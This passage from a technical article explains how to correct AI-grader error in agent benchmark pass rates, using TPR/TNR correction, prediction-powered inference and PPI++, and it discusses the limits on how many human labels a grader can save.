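All three corrected figures are above 50%, but their intervals are too wide to rule out a rate below 50%. The headline claim may still be true, but the paper's evidence doesn't establish it.

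### How the uncertainty grows

The intervals in that table combine the luck of which tasks the benchmark contains with the uncertainty in TPR and TNR. If n is the number of graded tasks, and people labelled m₁ successes and m₀ failures, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

**√( observed × (1 − observed) / n + g² × TPR × (1 − TPR) / m₁ + (1 − g)² × TNR × (1 − TNR) / m₀ ) / (TPR + TNR − 1)**

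For a reported pass rate of 50% on the benchmark's 258 tasks, the usual interval is 44%–56%, and the corrected interval is 51%–83%. Grading an unlimited number of tasks would narrow the corrected interval only to 54%–80%. Nearly all of the remaining width comes from measuring the TPR on just 44 successes, so labelling another hundred successes would narrow the interval far more than grading another thousand tasks.

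Dividing by TPR + TNR − 1 magnifies every error in the numerator, so the result becomes useless as that quantity nears zero. The next table assumes an agent with a true success rate of 60%, 500 graded tasks, and human labels on 100 successes and 100 failures:

| TPR | TNR | TPR + TNR − 1 | 95% margin on the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | ± 6 points |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | ± 11 points |
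| 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.21 | ± 24 points |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | ± 82 points |

If people labelled 200 randomly chosen answers from the agent and the team ignored the grader, the margin of error would be about 7 points. Only the first grader gives a smaller margin after correction. With the others, the correction makes sense only if the human labels already exist, for example from a check on earlier agents.

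The formula can also return impossible values. The grader in the third row passes 75% of answers that should fail, so an observed pass rate of 73% would give a corrected rate of minus 10%. That may be due to chance in a small sample, or it may mean that the error rates don't apply to this agent.

### When the error rates differ between agents

The correction's weakest point is that it uses one TPR and one TNR for every agent. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, the Qwen grader scored the five Qwen agents an average of 6.8 points higher than the Gemini grader did, but scored the five other agents only 1.3 points higher. A single pair of error rates can't remove a bias that favors some agents over others.

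On the same runs, the Sonnet grader gave GPT-5.4 a pass rate of 41.5% and Qwen 3.5-27B 34.9%, while the Qwen grader scored them almost equally, at 47.2% and 47.3%. After correction, GPT-5.4 leads by 55% to 45% with the Sonnet grader, and both agents have 39% with the Qwen grader. Chance may explain part of this disagreement, but the formula can't resolve it because it rescales every agent's score from a given grader in the same way.

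Correcting pass rates with a shared TPR and TNR can widen a false gap between agents that the grader treats differently. Suppose two agents both succeed 60% of the time and the grader has a TNR of 0.80 for both, but its TPR is 0.95 for one and 0.85 for the other. Their pass rates are 65% and 59%. Correcting both with the average TPR of 0.90 gives 64% and 56%, which widens the false gap from 6 points to nearly 9. The same thing happened on a much larger scale with Fiedler's biology questions.

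Measuring the rates separately for each agent solves the problem, but it requires human labels on every agent's answers. A team with such labels can use them more efficiently.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small set of human labels with a large set of model predictions. For a pass rate, the grader first judges all of an agent's answers. People then label a random sample of them, and the team adds the average difference between the human label and the grader's verdict:

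**g = grader's pass rate on all answers + average of (human label − grader's verdict) on the sample**

A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, so each false fail adds 1 to the sum of differences and each false pass subtracts 1. In the 100 runs from *MM-ToolSandBox*, Sonnet made 12 false fails and 2 false passes, so the average difference was +0.10. If Sonnet passed 38% of a large set of similar runs, the corrected estimate would be 48%.

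The method only requires that people label a random sample of the answers whose pass rate the team wants to know. TPR and TNR can differ between agents and between kinds of task. The 10 points can't be carried over to a different agent. For an agent that scores 50%, adding 10 points would give 60%, but the earlier formula gives 67%, because an agent that succeeds more often has more good answers that a strict grader can wrongly fail.

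The grader helps because the differences vary less than the labels themselves. People passed 44 of the 100 runs and failed 56, so an estimate from human labels alone depends heavily on which runs end up in the sample. The human label and the grader's verdict differed on only 14 runs. The next table compares the methods for a random sample of 100 labelled runs with these error rates, assuming that the grader has judged a very large number of runs:

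| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ± 9.7 points |
| Correction with TPR and TNR | ± 9.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 7.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | ± 6.7 points |

The correction with TPR and TNR does poorly because it uses the labeled sample only to measure the grader's error rates, and not to estimate directly how often this agent succeeded. Its advantage is that a team can reuse old labels for a new agent if the grader's error rates are the same for both agents.

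Prediction-powered inference needs a separate sample of human-labelled answers for each agent. For two agents like these, a true difference of 5 points is twice its standard error with about 420 labelled answers per agent. Using human labels alone would take about 790 per agent.

A poor grader can make the basic version worse than using no grader. The typical grader in *Beyond Consensus* passed three-quarters of the bad comments on student programs. With that grader, 100 labels are only as useful as about 75 would be without one.

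*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this by multiplying the grader's verdicts by a weight estimated from the data. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves the grader out. With the best weight and plenty of graded answers, each human label is worth 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels used without the grader, where ρ is the correlation between the human labels and the grader's verdicts. For the typical grader in *Beyond Consensus*, 100 labels are worth 106. The human checks in three of the four newer benchmarks suggest larger gains: 100 labels are worth about 210 with Sonnet in *MM-ToolSandBox*, 230 with GPT-4o in *Beyond Case Law* and 330 with Qwen3-32B in *AMA-Bench*. The sample from *ShellBench* would need reweighting before the same calculation could be done.

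### How many human labels a grader can save

In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that when the grader is no better than the model it grades, no such method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited verdicts from the grader.

The result applies when each answer is either right or wrong and a random sample of answers has correct human labels. "No better" means that the grader's accuracy, the share of answers it judges correctly, is no higher than the agent's success rate. The limit therefore matters most for very successful agents, because their success rate is hard for any grader to match.

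If an agent succeeds on 90% of its tasks, a grader that passes everything is right 90% of the time, but its verdicts contain no information. The most useful grader with the same accuracy errs only by failing correct answers. Out of 100 answers, it fails the 10 wrong ones and 10 correct ones. Its ρ² is 0.44, so 100 labels are worth 180. More generally, for an agent that succeeds at least half the time and a grader whose accuracy equals that success rate, the best possible multiplier is twice the success rate. It approaches 2 only as the success rate approaches 100%.

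Real graders don't always make the most useful kind of error, and Dorner and colleagues found smaller savings in practice than the limit allows. The typical grader in *Beyond Consensus* was right about 91% of the time on writers that succeeded 92% of the time, so the limit applies to it. It could have made each human label as informative as up to about 1.85 labels without the grader, but the measured figure was 1.06.

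The limit doesn't apply where judging an answer is easier than producing one. In *AMA-Bench*, Qwen3-32B is a weaker agent than GPT-5.2, with 52% of its answers graded correct compared with 72% for GPT-5.2. But as a grader with reference answers, it judged 93% of GPT-5.2's answers correctly, well above the 68% that GPT-5.2 got right in that sample, so it can save more than half of the labels. People had to write and cross-check 2,496 questions and answers to create the references, but these can be reused for every later agent, unlike labels on one agent's answers.
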